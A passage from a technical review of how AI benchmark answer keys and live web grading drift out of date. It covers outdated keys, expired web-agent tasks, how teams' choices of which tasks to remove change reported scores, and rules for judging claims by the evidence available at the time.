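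However, a key can disagree with the web without being out of date. When people checked 105 of the retrieved answers, they accepted 89.52%. A wrong answer from the web usually makes a correct key look outdated, so this alone could make the drift scores up to about ten points too high. Keys that were already wrong on the day of release also count as drift. The study didn't run the same search on questions with permanent answers, which would have shown how much disagreement arises without any change in the facts.

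One error works in the other direction. The model judging the evidence was instructed to accept a reasonable answer even if the data was not the most recent, and to object to old information only if it was more than a decade out of date. Some "current" answers may therefore have been old ones that matched an old key.

### Whether newer models really lose more

GPT-4o-mini has the highest misleading rate on four of the five benchmarks, and Qwen2.5-14B has the highest on SelfAware. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that newer models are more exposed. The argument is sound, but their data supports it only weakly. Llama 3.2 3B, released fourteen months after Llama 2 7B, has a lower misleading rate on all five.

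A model can lose a point to an outdated key only if it gives the current answer, so a more capable model has more points to lose regardless of its age. On TriviaQA, the key rejected 38% of the GPT-4o-mini answers that agreed with the web and 49% of such answers from Llama 2. On Natural Questions, it rejected 65% for GPT-4o-mini and 59% for Llama 2. GPT-4o-mini's higher rates seem to come mainly from its greater overall knowledge. Separating age from ability would require models of similar ability with different training cutoffs, and these eight differ in both.

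The eight models are also small and old by current standards. Seven have between 3 and 14 billion parameters, all eight came out between July 2023 and September 2024, and none is a reasoning model. A system that always gave the current answer would have a misleading rate equal to the drift score, so a recent model with a search tool could lose considerably more points to outdated answer keys than any of these eight.

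### Outdated passages in BoolQ

Each BoolQ question comes with a passage that is supposed to contain the answer, but the results so far come from asking the questions without it. When Jiang and colleagues added the passages, GPT-4o-mini's alignment gap fell from 4.4 points to −14.9 and Qwen2.5-7B's from 2.7 to −12.2. All four models whose answers had matched the web more often than the key now matched the key more often. The gap hardly changed for Llama 2, whose answers already matched the key more often.

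The models evidently answered from the passage rather than from what they had learned in training. This is the right behavior for BoolQ, which is a reading test. Its keys are wrong only if someone uses them to measure knowledge of the present. A question about what the passage supports has a key that can't go out of date, so the developer has to decide whether the score is meant to measure reading or current knowledge.

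In their reply to peer reviewers, Jiang and colleagues gave the example of a BoolQ question about whether people have to pay to use ITV Hub, a British streaming service. The key is "yes", but in 2025 viewers could watch free with adverts or pay to avoid them. However, the passage that accompanies the question describes a paid subscription for watching without adverts, which suggests that the ordinary service was free then too and that the key may have been wrong from the start.

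### From a misleading rate to points on a benchmark

A misleading rate of 24% sounds alarming, but it applies only to time-sensitive questions. To find the effect on the whole benchmark, Jiang and colleagues multiply by the share of questions that are time-sensitive:

adjusted accuracy = measured accuracy + misleading rate × (time-sensitive questions / all questions)

If 10% of the questions are time-sensitive and the key misleads on 20% of those, the score is too low by at most 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, or 2 points. The shortfall may be smaller because the model may also have earned points for outdated answers. Using the alignment gap instead of the misleading rate subtracts those points and gives the net effect.

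For GPT-4o-mini, the paper's figures give:

| Benchmark | Points lost to outdated keys | Net understatement |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| BoolQ | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Natural Questions | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| SelfAware | 2.5 | 1.7 |

Most of these effects are small, but together they can raise one model's score and lower another's. On BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, Llama 3.1 8B scores 70.0% and Qwen2.5-14B scores 59.1% when graded against the answer key. When graded against answers found on the web, Llama scores 57.6% and Qwen scores 63.8%. Over the whole of BoolQ, the outdated keys shift the difference between the two by 2.4 points in Llama's favour, enough to reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

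One of the peer reviewers multiplied the time-sensitive share by the drift score to get the share of the whole benchmark with an outdated key, which ranged from 0.82% for TriviaQA to 8.77% for BoolQ. The reviewer thought Jiang and colleagues should admit how small some of these numbers were. They replied that averaging over the whole benchmark hides the bias, because only time-sensitive questions can show it.

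Each side is right about a different use of the score. Someone who wants to know how well a model keeps up with changing facts should look only at the time-sensitive questions. Someone comparing overall scores needs the reviewer's number, which is also the most that a fully up-to-date system could lose. BoolQ's figure depends on the doubtful drift score and should be between 4% and 5.5%. TruthfulQA's figure is 7.2%, so a system that got every current answer right would score no more than about 93%.

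### Outdated keys on live websites

Tasks on live websites can be worse affected, because they often ask for numbers that the site updates. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes an agent that came second in a competition based on WebRetriever, a benchmark of 1,550 tasks on 800 live sites. In the competition's track, the agent starts from a given page, operates the site's menus and filters, and returns one answer that a grader can check exactly.

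Han developed the agent on 100 public tasks and sorted them by outcome. In 13 tasks, either the site's data had changed since the key was written or the key used a different definition from the agent's, such as global warming potential over 100 years instead of 20. The agent answered about 55 of the 100 correctly in at least one run, so these mismatches account for a sizeable part of the apparent failures. WebRetriever dates from 2026, so its keys were probably much newer than BoolQ's.

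The count has its weaknesses. It is one developer's analysis of his own agent's failures, and Han doesn't separate outdated keys from differences in definition. It may also miss some bad keys, since 16 of the sites were unreachable from his network and he couldn't compare their keys with the live data. (The next section deals with tasks that become impossible to complete.)

### Questions with permanent answers

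The simplest fix is to ask only about facts that don't change. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI, and required that reference answers should not change over time. Question writers often had to make a question more specific to meet this rule. They also had to link to a page supporting the answer, and a question was kept only if a second person independently gave the same answer. Every question had to be answerable as of 31 December 2023, so that the test would be fair to models with training data up to that date.

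To update an existing benchmark, a developer can remove the questions whose answers change over time. *Shared Doubt* (2026) filtered MKQA, a question set from around 2019, by asking a language model whether each answer would be the same in 2015, 2019 and 2024. This takes little work, but scores on the reduced set are not comparable with published scores on the full set.

Neither approach measures current knowledge. A model that has learned nothing since 2023 can still do well on SimpleQA. It's also easy to mistake a changeable fact for a permanent one, especially if the question is in the past tense. For example, the answer to "How many Oscar awards did Meryl Streep win?" changes if she wins another.

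### Keys tied to the date of the question

A developer can keep questions about changing facts in a test by attaching a date to each question. *CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) contains 4,409 questions, and 46% of them have answers that change. For 10% of the questions, such as those about Costco's share price, the answer changes within seconds. For another 13% it changes up to once a day, and for 23% up to once a year.

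They also saved a database of structured facts and up to 50 web pages for each question. For the two fastest-changing classes, they saved this material while writing the questions, so that the answer key and the evidence came from the same moment. If a system works only from the saved material, its answer about a past share price can still be graded years later. They estimate that the saved pages contain the necessary fact for 85% of the questions. The rest test whether a system admits that it doesn't know.

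The system needs to be given the time that the question refers to. When Wei and colleagues test models on CRAG, they state the time of each question to the second, in Pacific time. Their grader receives only the question, the key and the answer, without the time. This works as long as the key matches the stated time, but the grader can't detect a key that doesn't.

This design tests how well a system reads a fixed set of pages, without live search, so it leaves out much of what a search agent does. An agent searching today's web would have to work out what was true at the stated time, and it may find no record of a share price at a particular second.

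### Keys updated regularly

A third kind of benchmark keeps its questions in the present tense and updates the answer keys. Jiang and colleagues name FreshQA and RealTime QA as the main examples, and note that FreshQA's maintainers also search the web for current answers. This is the only one of the four designs that directly tests whether a system knows what is true today.

Answer keys need continual updating, though this can be cheap. Jiang and colleagues spent $49.53, almost all of it on search fees, to look up the 798 time-sensitive questions in Natural Questions, or about 6 cents each. If their search was as accurate on these questions as in the sample, it would have put a wrong answer into about 84 of the 798 keys. That is better than leaving a third of them outdated, but people would still have to check the changes. The researchers don't recommend the method as a substitute for proper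 maintenance.

Updating a key doesn't help with older submissions. In the software example, a key updated on 1 April would have listed 4.3, and the agent's correct report of 4.2 would still have failed. A regularly updated benchmark works only if the grader uses the edition that was current when the system answered, so its maintainers need to keep every edition. Scores from different editions aren't strictly comparable, because the right answers have changed.

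### Keys with an interval and dated evidence

The most complete fix is to store every value of a fact with its start and end dates. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) uses a simple version of this, in which each question record contains the yes/no answer before a change, the answer after it, and the year of the change. Recording only the year is too coarse for many purposes, because either answer could be right for a submission from that year.

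For the software library, a fuller key might look like this, if version 4.1 came out on 8 January:

| Latest version | True from | True until | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 8 January | 20 February | Screenshot of the project page, 15 January |
| 4.2 | 20 February | 28 March | Screenshot of the dated release list, 10 April |
| 4.3 | 28 March | Not known; last confirmed 10 April | Screenshot of the dated release list, 10 April |

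The grader looks up the task time, 3 March, and finds 4.2. It can use the same table to grade a submission from January or to check whether a claim is still valid on 10 April. The table has no confirmed answer for a submission dated 5 May, so the grader should ask for the key to be checked instead of giving a verdict. With an ordinary key, which has no such limit, the grader would keep failing people indefinitely after the answer changed.

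In its fact-checking instructions, *LEAF* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, dates an entry that combines several facts by when the latest one became public. An entry that said "version 4.2, which passed a security audit on 5 March" would date from 5 March at the earliest, even if the version came out in February.

The evidence column follows advice from Han, who suggests that maintainers of benchmarks on live sites store a timestamped screenshot with each reference answer. A later reader can then tell whether a key was once right or was always wrong. The screenshot may also reveal a difference in definition. For example, if an agent reported the 20-year figure and the screenshot shows a table labelled "100-year", the label could explain why the agent's answer doesn't match the key. A screenshot can't prove that the page was correct, and it can't show when a value first became true unless the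 page gives the date.

To maintain a dated answer key, somebody has to notice each change, date it and save the proof, whereas an ordinary key needs only one line per question. For the holder of an office or the latest version of a software library, that may mean adding a few rows a year. A share price would need a continuous record, and a request like the Normandy itinerary has too many good answers to list.

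## Web pages and tasks that change before grading

Live grading needs no answer key, but a page that the agent cited may have changed by the time the grader opens it.

### How a cited page can change

Drift is a change over time, in pages or anything else a grader relies on, that alters the grade of an unchanged submission. An outdated answer key is one cause of it. On the live web it has several others:

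| Change | Example | What the grader may find |
|---|---|---|
| Edited value | A shop raises a backpack's price from $70 to $80 | A price that contradicts the submission |
| Edited text | A software project rewrites its home page without the version number | Nothing about the claim |
| Redirect | A shop sends visitors from a discontinued product to its home page | A page that loads but concerns something else |
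| Deletion | A landlord takes down a listing after letting the flat | An error message |
| Blocked access | A site asks visitors to prove that they are human | The test, without the page behind it |
| Personalised page | A site chooses its content by the visitor's country | A different version from the one the agent saw |

A redirect can mislead a grader more than a deletion, because another page loads normally with no obvious sign that the original is gone. The grader may conclude that the agent cited a page that never supported its claim.

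Websites personalise their pages, so the agent and the grader can see different content even in the same minute. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) audited WebVoyager, a widely used test of 643 tasks on 15 live websites. It found that the sports site ESPN may show or hide whole sports, such as ice hockey, depending on the visitor's location. Amazon adapts its language to the region, and sites in the European Union may have to put a cookie banner in front of the page. The correct answer can also depend on the time of day, as in the task of finding locksmiths in Texas City that are "open now".

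Blocking also depends on the visitor. Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) measured blocking in *Back to Basics* while testing their own web agents. In two runs over all of WebVoyager, 93% of the 86 attempts on the Cambridge Dictionary site ended with the agent reporting a check for automated visitors, compared with at most 2.4% on each of the other 14 sites. In Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 sites, nine sites blocked at least half of the attempts, affecting 20 tasks. The checks became more frequent as one address sent more requests, so the researchers waited two minutes between attempts on the same site.

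Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RMSWeb*, did gain access to the dictionary site. They found that its defences reacted to how their browser identified itself. They ran the 43 dictionary tasks separately with a different setting and included them in their results, whereas Pham-Dinh's team dropped all 43. Both teams were running agents, but a grader that opens hundreds of cited pages from one address could easily face the same checks.

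### Grading the same answers 20 and 30 days later

Huang and colleagues measured how delay affects live grades on EverydayBench, their set of 77 everyday tasks. The grader, GPT-5.4, compares the agent's claims with the cited pages, then scores each part of the submission from 1 to 5. A weighted average of these scores is converted to a percentage. The researchers graded the same set of submissions, covering all 77 tasks, three times.

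| Delay before grading | Mean score | Change from first grading |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 68.98% | |
| 20 days | 63.01% | −5.97 points |
| 30 days | 61.42% | −7.56 points |

The submissions didn't change, so the drop in score must come from the web or the grader. Random variation in the grader is too small to explain it, since five gradings of another fixed set stayed within 0.74 points of each other. The score fell by about 0.30 points a day over the first 20 days and 0.16 a day over the next ten. This slowing would fit the most changeable facts changing first, but three measurements are too few to establish the shape of the decline.

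A loss of this size matters more for pass rates than for averages. A submission passes EverydayBench if it scores at least 85% and no part scores below 3. Across the 19 agent configurations on the main leaderboard, 31.7% of submissions pass, but only 18.4% would pass with a cutoff of 90%. Taking 5 points off every score has roughly the same effect as raising the cutoff by 5 points. If the loss were the same for all submissions, a delay of less than three weeks could therefore turn about two fifths of passes into fails. But the loss probably falls mostly on submissions that quote prices, availability and similar facts.

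Huang's team also did new runs of three agents in two rounds 30 days apart, and graded each round promptly. All three agents used Codex, OpenAI's software for running agents. Their scores showed no systematic decline, and their ranking by average score stayed the same. On individual tasks, 299 of 342 pairwise orderings of the agents (87.4%) stayed the same. Three agents on 77 tasks form only 231 pairs, so the 342 orderings must come from more than one comparison of two rounds.

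### What the two experiments separate

A lower score after a month could mean that the tasks have become harder, for instance because sites have broken or started to block agents, or that the old answers have gone out of date. The fresh runs started a month later and faced the tasks as they were then, so their score should also have fallen if the tasks had become harder. It didn't, so most of the 7.56 points probably reflect outdated answers.

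Live scores are therefore reasonably comparable when every agent works and is graded in the same period. An agent graded immediately would have an unearned lead of seven or eight points over one graded a month later. Storing both agents' answers and grading them together removes most of that lead, but an agent that quotes many prices would presumably still lose more points than one that quotes few.

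EverydayBench judges answers by whether they are valid at grading time, so the old answers should lose these points. If it instead judged them by whether they were true when the task was done, nearly all of the decline would be error.

The averages also can't show why a particular claim lost its support. Suppose an agent reports that a shop closes at eight, as the shop's page states, and a month later the page lists nine. The live page doesn't show whether the shop changed its hours, which would mean the claim was true when the agent made it, or corrected an error, which would mean the claim was false from the start even though the page supported it.

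Delayed grading makes the problem worse. Huang and colleagues describe an agent that was asked for the next meeting of a computer vision conference, CVPR 2027. It answered that the conference would be in Nashville, the city of an earlier meeting, on dates not yet published. The page it cited gave Seattle, 20 to 25 June. The researchers could attribute the mistake to the agent because the grader checked soon after it answered. A grader checking a month later would find the same mismatch if a careful agent had answered before the organisers published the place and dates.

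Another of their tests suggests that the decline understates how much the web changed. They took claims that the grader had found supported, altered one value in each, such as a price, and graded them again. The grader detected 103 of the 120 alterations (85.8%). Changing a price creates the same mismatch whether the change is in the submission or on the page, so the grader probably also misses about one in seven values that change on the web.

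It also raises false alarms. Of 120 supported claims that the researchers left unaltered, 14 lost their "supported" verdict. A single claim that passes in March and fails in April is therefore weak evidence that its page changed. Averages are less affected, because random mistakes also turn some failures into passes.

### When the cited page won't open

EverydayBench has the grader record a claim as "unverified" rather than false if the cited page won't open. A missing page is no evidence against the claim. In one task, the agent must find a studio to rent and cite the property's own listing for each rent and availability date. Landlords usually take listings down once they have a tenant, so an agent may have quoted the rent correctly from a page that is gone a week later.

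The grader considers an unverified claim when it scores the parts of the submission, rather than failing the task automatically, because one unreachable page may matter little to the whole. The claim can still lower the score, since full marks for a part may require evidence for its claims. Some of the 30-day decline may therefore come from pages that disappeared rather than facts that changed.

A rule that excuses dead links also protects agents that make up web addresses, because a grader that sees only an error message can't distinguish an invented source from a deleted one.

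The agent's browsing history can help a grader judge whether a dead link was invented. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) presents KNOWS, a set of 110 tasks in which an agent researches a subject on the web and produces a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. Its grading programs receive a list of the addresses the agent visited and, where a task requires citations, check that the cited sources are on the list. If a dead link appears in the history, the agent at least tried to open it. If the history also showed that the page had loaded, the agent would be unlikely to have invented the link. The grader would still need a stored copy of the page to check what it contained.

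### Tasks that expire

The web can also change so much that nobody can complete a task any more. WebVoyager includes a request for a hotel in Bali from 1 to 4 January 2024, which no booking site has been able to satisfy since. Akkil and colleagues counted more than 75 of its 643 tasks with fixed dates like these. Other tasks stopped working when sites removed a function or changed their layout. WebVoyager's creators have not actively maintained it, so each team that uses it has made its own repairs:

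| System tested | Tasks used | Tasks removed | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 643 | None | 73.2% |
| Convergence | 640 | 3 | 82% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 635 | 8 as "invalid" | 85.8% |
| Fara-7B | 595 | 48 as impossible | 73.5% |
| Browser Use | 588 | 55 as "impossible" | 89% |
| RMSWeb, 8B version | 588 | 55 as outdated | 86.4% |
| MiniWebAgent | 536 | 107 for three reasons | 65.5% |
| OpenAI Operator | Unknown | Unknown | 87% |

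The results in the last column can't be used to rank the systems, because the systems attempted different tasks in different months and the teams judged success differently.

The teams disagree about which tasks are impossible. According to Akkil's team, many of the 55 tasks that Browser Use removed were merely difficult. *RMSWeb* started from Browser Use's selection and also leaves out 55 tasks, apparently the same ones, but describes them as outdated and impossible to fix by changing their dates. Removing tasks that are hard but possible makes the test easier, and readers can't tell this from the final percentage alone.

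Rewording tasks can have the same effect. One WebVoyager task asks for a chocolate chip cookie recipe with a five-star rating. Skyvern's developers changed this to at least 4.5 stars, which many more recipes satisfy. Such edits don't change the number of tasks, so two teams could both report results on 635 tasks but have run different tests.

Pham-Dinh and colleagues document their cuts unusually well. They started from the 595 tasks used for Fara-7B, which already excluded 48 tasks as impossible. They then removed the 43 tasks on the dictionary site that blocked them and 16 more that they had run with outdated wording from 2023 and 2024, leaving 536. They based these removals on the websites and the wording of the tasks, never on whether a particular agent had succeeded.

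They also report that one version of their agent, which they had run on every task, scored 60.3% on the full 643 tasks and 69.2% on the 536 they kept. It had completed about 388 tasks, including 17 of the 107 they removed. If another team had removed only the 55 tasks on Browser Use's list, and the agent had failed all of them, its score would have been 388 out of 588, or 66.0%. The same run could therefore be reported as 60%, up to 66%, or 69%, depending on which list is used, and many papers on web agents claim improvements smaller than that difference.

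The 17 successes came from tasks that somebody had called impossible, blocked or outdated. Either the agent found a way to complete them or the grader, a language model, accepted answers it should have rejected. Both would be good reasons to publish the list of removed tasks with the results.

Akkil and colleagues propose that when a task becomes impossible, the benchmark's maintainers should formally remove it and recalculate all earlier scores without it. Recalculating is only possible if every team has published its result on each task. Where those results exist, readers can compare two agents on the tasks both teams kept, without needing an official list.

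### Moving a task's dates forward

When the dates in a task have passed, most teams try moving them into the future before removing the task. Agent-E's developers added eight months to each date. Pham-Dinh's team added three years to the dates in 64 hotel and flight tasks, which kept the month, the day and the length of stay. *RMSWeb* refers only to "future dates", and many studies give no details.

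The choice of dates affects how hard the task is. On many booking sites an agent has to click through a calendar month by month, so booking a stay eleven months away takes more steps than booking one three weeks away, with more chances for error. Adding whole years also changes the day of the week. WebVoyager has a request for a Paris hotel "for the weekend of March 3-5, 2024", and if the dates were moved three years later, the stay would begin on a Wednesday.

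Akkil's team replaced fixed dates with a formula in Emergence WebVoyager, their 535-task revision of the test. A short program fills in the dates on the day of the run. The Bali stay, for example, now begins 20 days after the run and lasts four nights instead of the original three, so even a careful repair can alter a task slightly. In tasks that depend on the hour, they changed wording such as "open now" to "open at 10.00AM".

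Relative dates keep the task possible and the requested dates equally far ahead of each run, but the task still changes between runs in different months. A search for a hotel in Bali in late May will return different results from one for the new year, with different prices and vacancies. To grade the answer later, the developer has to save the task's wording with the dates filled in, as well as the formula that generates them.

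The revised test also has rules for blocked access. A person may help the agent get past a human-verification test on a site the task requires. The agent may retry after an outage, a block or a limit on requests, but not after its own mistakes, including bugs in its software. Earlier teams treated these events inconsistently. Agent-E's developers counted them as failures, and most other teams didn't explain what they did. The revised test also recommends running from an American internet address, which reduces differences due to location.

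With these rules, OpenAI's Operator completed 68.6% of the tasks, compared with the 87% that OpenAI had reported on its own selection from the original. Akkil's team presents this as evidence that its method is more rigorous, which may be true. But the 18-point gap doesn't measure the effect of expired tasks, because the team also replaced easy tasks with harder ones, required the agent to use a particular website and had people judge every result.

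### Who repairs the tasks

Some newer benchmarks are designed with these changes in mind. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) has 130 long research tasks and encourages tasks whose answers change over time. Each task has its own grading program, which contains the conditions an answer must meet but no fixed answer. If the task is to choose furniture within a budget, the program extracts the names, prices and web addresses from the submission and checks them against the cited pages. The program therefore needs no repair after an ordinary change in the shop's catalogue, but the task would become impossible if the shop closed its website.

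KNOWS takes nearly the opposite approach. Gill and colleagues aimed for tasks whose answers don't depend on the date and appear on more than one website. They can't guarantee this for every task, so they also adopted a maintenance policy, modelled on that of Mind2Web 2:

- The team keeps a list of the 23 web addresses and 20 tasks for which the grading programs rely on data from particular websites. People check the list at intervals.
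- An automatic check runs in parallel, and it will replace the manual one only after it has proved consistently accurate.
- If a change to a website makes a task much harder, easier or impossible, the team updates the task or replaces it with one of similar scope and complexity.
- Every change to a task or grading program produces a new version of the benchmark, and the team archives the old one. Users can also report problems.

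The version number is the most useful part for anyone reading old results because it prevents the confusion over WebVoyager, where two papers can report scores under the same benchmark name for different tasks. Archiving preserves the instructions and the grading programs but not the websites, so a researcher can look up exactly what an agent had to do in an old version and still be unable to run it again.

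The policy also depends on continued work, and KNOWS gives no fixed interval for the checks. Gill's team estimates that each task took 9 to 18 hours of expert work to create. Replacing a tenth of the 110 tasks would take roughly 100 to 200 hours, which may be hard to find once the paper is out and its authors have moved on. Mind2Web 2 needed at least 1,000 hours for its 130 tasks, or nearly eight hours each. Moving a date takes far less work, which may be why far more teams repair old tasks than replace them.

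### Software tests that depend on the day they run

Software tests often grade submitted computer programs by running them and comparing what they do with what they should do. The results can change over time even though the tests contain no language model and needn't open a web page, because a test can depend on the outside world in less obvious ways.

A task can change before grading if it depends on other people's software. Suppose that on 3 March an agent writes a program that works with version 4.2 of the library from the earlier example. The tests install the newest version each time they run, so on 10 April they use 4.3. If the maintainers renamed a function in 4.3, the agent's program may crash and fail the tests, although it was correct for 4.2.

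The date can cause the same problem. A test might create a customer whose free trial ends on 31 March 2026 and check that the customer can log in. The test passes in March and fails from April onwards, however good the program is. These failures are easy to mistake for failures caused by the agent, because both produce the same kind of error message.

The third cause is outside services. KNOWS provides a documented example, though its grading programs check documents and spreadsheets instead of code. One group of tasks asks for a spreadsheet that tracks investments, and the grading program checks its stock prices against current market data. If the spreadsheet is graded a week later, prices that were correct when the agent entered them may no longer be close enough to pass.

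An outage can affect a grade even if no fact has changed. When Gill and colleagues used their programs to grade the work of Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, it failed 939 of 2,697 checks. In 667 of these, the program examined the work and rejected it. Another 114 failed because no browsing history was available. In the remaining 158, the intended check never ran, usually because the work lacked something the check needed. Those 158 also include failed requests to outside services and missing reference data, but the published counts don't show how many failures had each cause.

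Ten checks did the opposite and passed even though the program had verified nothing of substance, for reasons including an unreachable source. An outage could therefore lower or raise a score, depending on how the check was written. Recording "unverified", as EverydayBench does for pages, would avoid both mistakes.

Before grading any agent's work, a developer can detect many of these problems by running the tests on a known correct solution. Gill's team already has such solutions, because a person completed each task by hand and the team used the results to debug the grading program. Testing them again on the day of grading would show whether the program still accepts them. A spreadsheet that a person filled in with last month's stock prices would probably fail, and the developer would know not to blame the agent for the same failure.

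## Judging a claim by what could be known at the time

When a cited page has changed, a live grader can't distinguish an agent's carelessness from a later change in the facts. Judging support at task time separates the two, because the grader checks whether the evidence available when the agent made the claim justified it. The grader must first establish which evidence counts as available.

### What counts as available evidence

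Three definitions are in reach of a practical grader:

- *Public evidence* is every page that anyone could read at task time.
- *Reachable evidence* is the part of it that the agent's tools could open. It leaves out pages behind a log-in or a test for human visitors.
- *Findable evidence* is the part of the reachable evidence that a reasonable search would have turned up.

Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, use the widest of these. They assign every fact *f* the date τ(*f*) when it became verifiable in the real world, and admit it if τ(*f*) ≤ *t*, where *t* is the cutoff date. Their formula has no term for who could have verified the fact or how hard it was to find.

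The choice of which evidence to count determines which missed pages lower the grade. If all public evidence counts, the grade covers the agent together with its tools, and a page that the browser couldn't open counts against the product. If only reachable evidence counts, tool failures don't lower the grade, but missing any page the tools could open does. Counting findable evidence comes closest to judging the agent's own conduct, but somebody has to decide what a reasonable search is.

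### An invented example: the closed venue

On 3 March a user asks an agent for a hall that can host a dinner on 20 March. The agent opens the booking page of Harbour Hall, which lists that date as free, and recommends the hall as open and available. The hall closed for good on 28 February, but nobody took down the booking page. Whether the evidence available on 3 March supported the recommendation depends on when and where the owner announced the closure.

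| Closure notice | Public evidence | Reachable evidence | Findable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March, on the hall's home page | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| 1 March, on the hall's home page | Not supported | Not supported | Not supported |
| 1 March, only on a social network that requires a log-in | Not supported | Supported | Supported |
| 1 March, only on page 14 of a council's licensing report | Not supported | Not supported | Supported |

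The hall was closed on 3 March in every row, so truth at task time and validity at grading time both give the verdict "wrong" all four times. Only support distinguishes the agent that could not have learned of the closure from any web search from the one that would have found the notice with one more click.

In the row with the log-in, the agent couldn't open the page, but its search results may have included the title "Harbour Hall is closing". If they did, the agent had evidence of the closure and should have warned the user or chosen another hall.

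A second agent gets the same request and recommends Station Rooms without opening any page. Station Rooms is open, its website lists it as open, and 20 March is free. The recommendation is true, and all three bodies of evidence support it, because the evidence existed whether or not the agent looked at it. But the agent was right by luck, since the same method could just as easily have led it to recommend Harbour Hall.

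A verdict on the claim is therefore not yet a verdict on the agent. For the second kind, the grader needs the record of the agent's work and can apply two conditions:

1. The agent had evidence that was enough to justify the claim.
2. Nothing else that it saw, or that a reasonable search would have found, outweighed that evidence.

The agent that recommended Harbour Hall meets the first condition in every row and fails the second only where the notice was on the home page on 1 March. The agent that guessed Station Rooms fails the first. The first condition keeps guesses from passing, and the second avoids rewarding an agent for ending its search as soon as it finds one favourable page. For a fact that hardly ever changes, such as the Queen's breed of dog, what the agent learned in training may be enough evidence.

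### How much searching is reasonable

A grader who has seen the notice will find it hard to decide what a reasonable search would have found. Once the grader knows the closure was on page 14 of a licensing report, searching licensing reports looks like an obvious step.

*From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) measures a similar gap in medical diagnosis, using ten general-purpose language models. In the foresight condition, a model chose which evidence to obtain without knowing what it would show. In the hindsight condition, the same model saw the complete case except the diagnosis, then chose which evidence to use. With three pieces of evidence, accuracy was 33.1% in foresight and 73.5% in hindsight, a paired gap of 40.3 points (95% confidence interval 32.6 to 48.6). The models had the same medical knowledge in both conditions, so the difference comes from choosing what to look up. A grader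 that has every page has the same advantage over an agent searching for a closure notice, although the task is different.

It is safer to define the required search before anyone knows the result. For a recommended business, a developer might require the agent to open the home page and run one search for the name with the word "closed". A drug dose should require more checking. Another option is to test how easy the notice was to find by giving ten other agents the same request and the web as it stood on 3 March. Missing the notice was normal if only one of them finds it, but hard to excuse if eight do. This test requires a search tool that excludes later pages, which such tools often fail to do, as the next section explains.

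### Scheduled and completed events

The dinner is on 20 March, so part of the recommendation is about the future. On 3 March an agent can have good evidence that a hall has accepted a booking for the 20th, but no evidence that the dinner took place.

Ding and colleagues wrote explicit rules for such claims. In their method, GPT-5.4 receives an answer and a cutoff date and writes a short critique that ends in "right" or "wrong". They then train smaller models on the critiques. For encyclopedia-style answers, the rules given to GPT-5.4 amount to this:

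- Judge each claim by what people could reasonably have known on or before the cutoff.
- Accept a statement that an event was scheduled, planned, announced or expected, if people could have known this by then.
- Reject a statement that an event has already taken place, finished or opened if that happened after the cutoff.
- Mark the whole answer wrong if any claim in it breaks these rules.

One of their examples is an answer about the Tokyo Olympics, written as of 1 January 2020. The critique accepts the claim that the opening ceremony "was planned for July 24, 2020". The organisers later postponed the Games to 2021, but that doesn't change what they had planned in January. The critique rejects the claim that the torch relay "began on March 26, 2020", because on 1 January this was only a plan. Because of the postponement, the relay didn't in fact begin that day. The critique doesn't mention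 this, but the rule gives the right verdict without it.

The same distinction applies to the software library from the earlier sections. Suppose its maintainers have announced version 4.3 for 28 March. An agent writing on 3 March may report that plan, but if it writes that they released 4.3 on 28 March, it has claimed something that hasn't happened yet, even though a live grader would accept the sentence on 10 April.

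The fourth rule is convenient for producing training data but too coarse for grading a long report, because one premature verb would fail a report with fifty sound claims. Ding and colleagues score such answers claim by claim in their own tests.

They use a stricter rule for questions about unexpected events, where any specific future date counts as wrong. One question asks when rescuers brought twelve boys and their football coach out of a flooded cave in Thailand. The rescue ended on 10 July 2018, so with a cutoff of 10 June the only acceptable answer is "I don't know". A grader shouldn't apply this rule to scheduled events, because it would reject the planned date of the Tokyo opening ceremony.

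The training reduced the use of later information, which Ding and colleagues call leakage. For questions about events, the table shows how often a model correctly dated an event after the cutoff. For encyclopedia-style answers, it shows the share of claims that relied on later information and the share that earlier information supported.

| Model | Later dates given | Claims with later information | Accurate claims |
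|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.25% | 13.28% | 81.37% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.50% | 16.86% | 81.30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 42.00% | 15.75% | 79.82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before training | 76.75% | 21.82% | 61.67% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, after training | 0.75% | 14.04% | 66.24% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, before training | 69.80% | 23.34% | 69.49% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, after training | 5.80% | 11.76% | 73.81% |

The paper's headline reductions of 41.89 and 37.79 percentage points each average two very different effects. For the 7B model, leakage fell by 76.0 points on the questions and by 7.8 on the encyclopedia-style claims. The drop on the questions is less informative because every question concerned an event after the cutoff, so a model that always answered "I don't know" would have had a perfect leakage score of 0%. The drop on the claims is more convincing because accuracy also rose.

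When Ding and colleagues trained the 7B model on critiques that only checked whether claims were true, instead of critiques about dates, its leakage on encyclopedia-style claims was 22.01%, about the same as before any training. Learning to check facts evidently didn't teach the model to check dates. A grader told only to verify the facts may likewise pass a claim that became true only later.

"Use only information available before May 1, 2009" also led to less leakage than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", and the instruction worked better before the question than after it. A grader's instructions can easily be written this way, but all these results come from models that were answering questions. The paper gives no error rate for the critiques' verdicts, which someone building a grader would need.

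### How knowing the outcome distorts judgement

Even with clear rules, a grader with information about Harbour Hall's closure may score the recommendation too low. Psychologists distinguish two such errors in people. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by its result even when the odds at the time are known.

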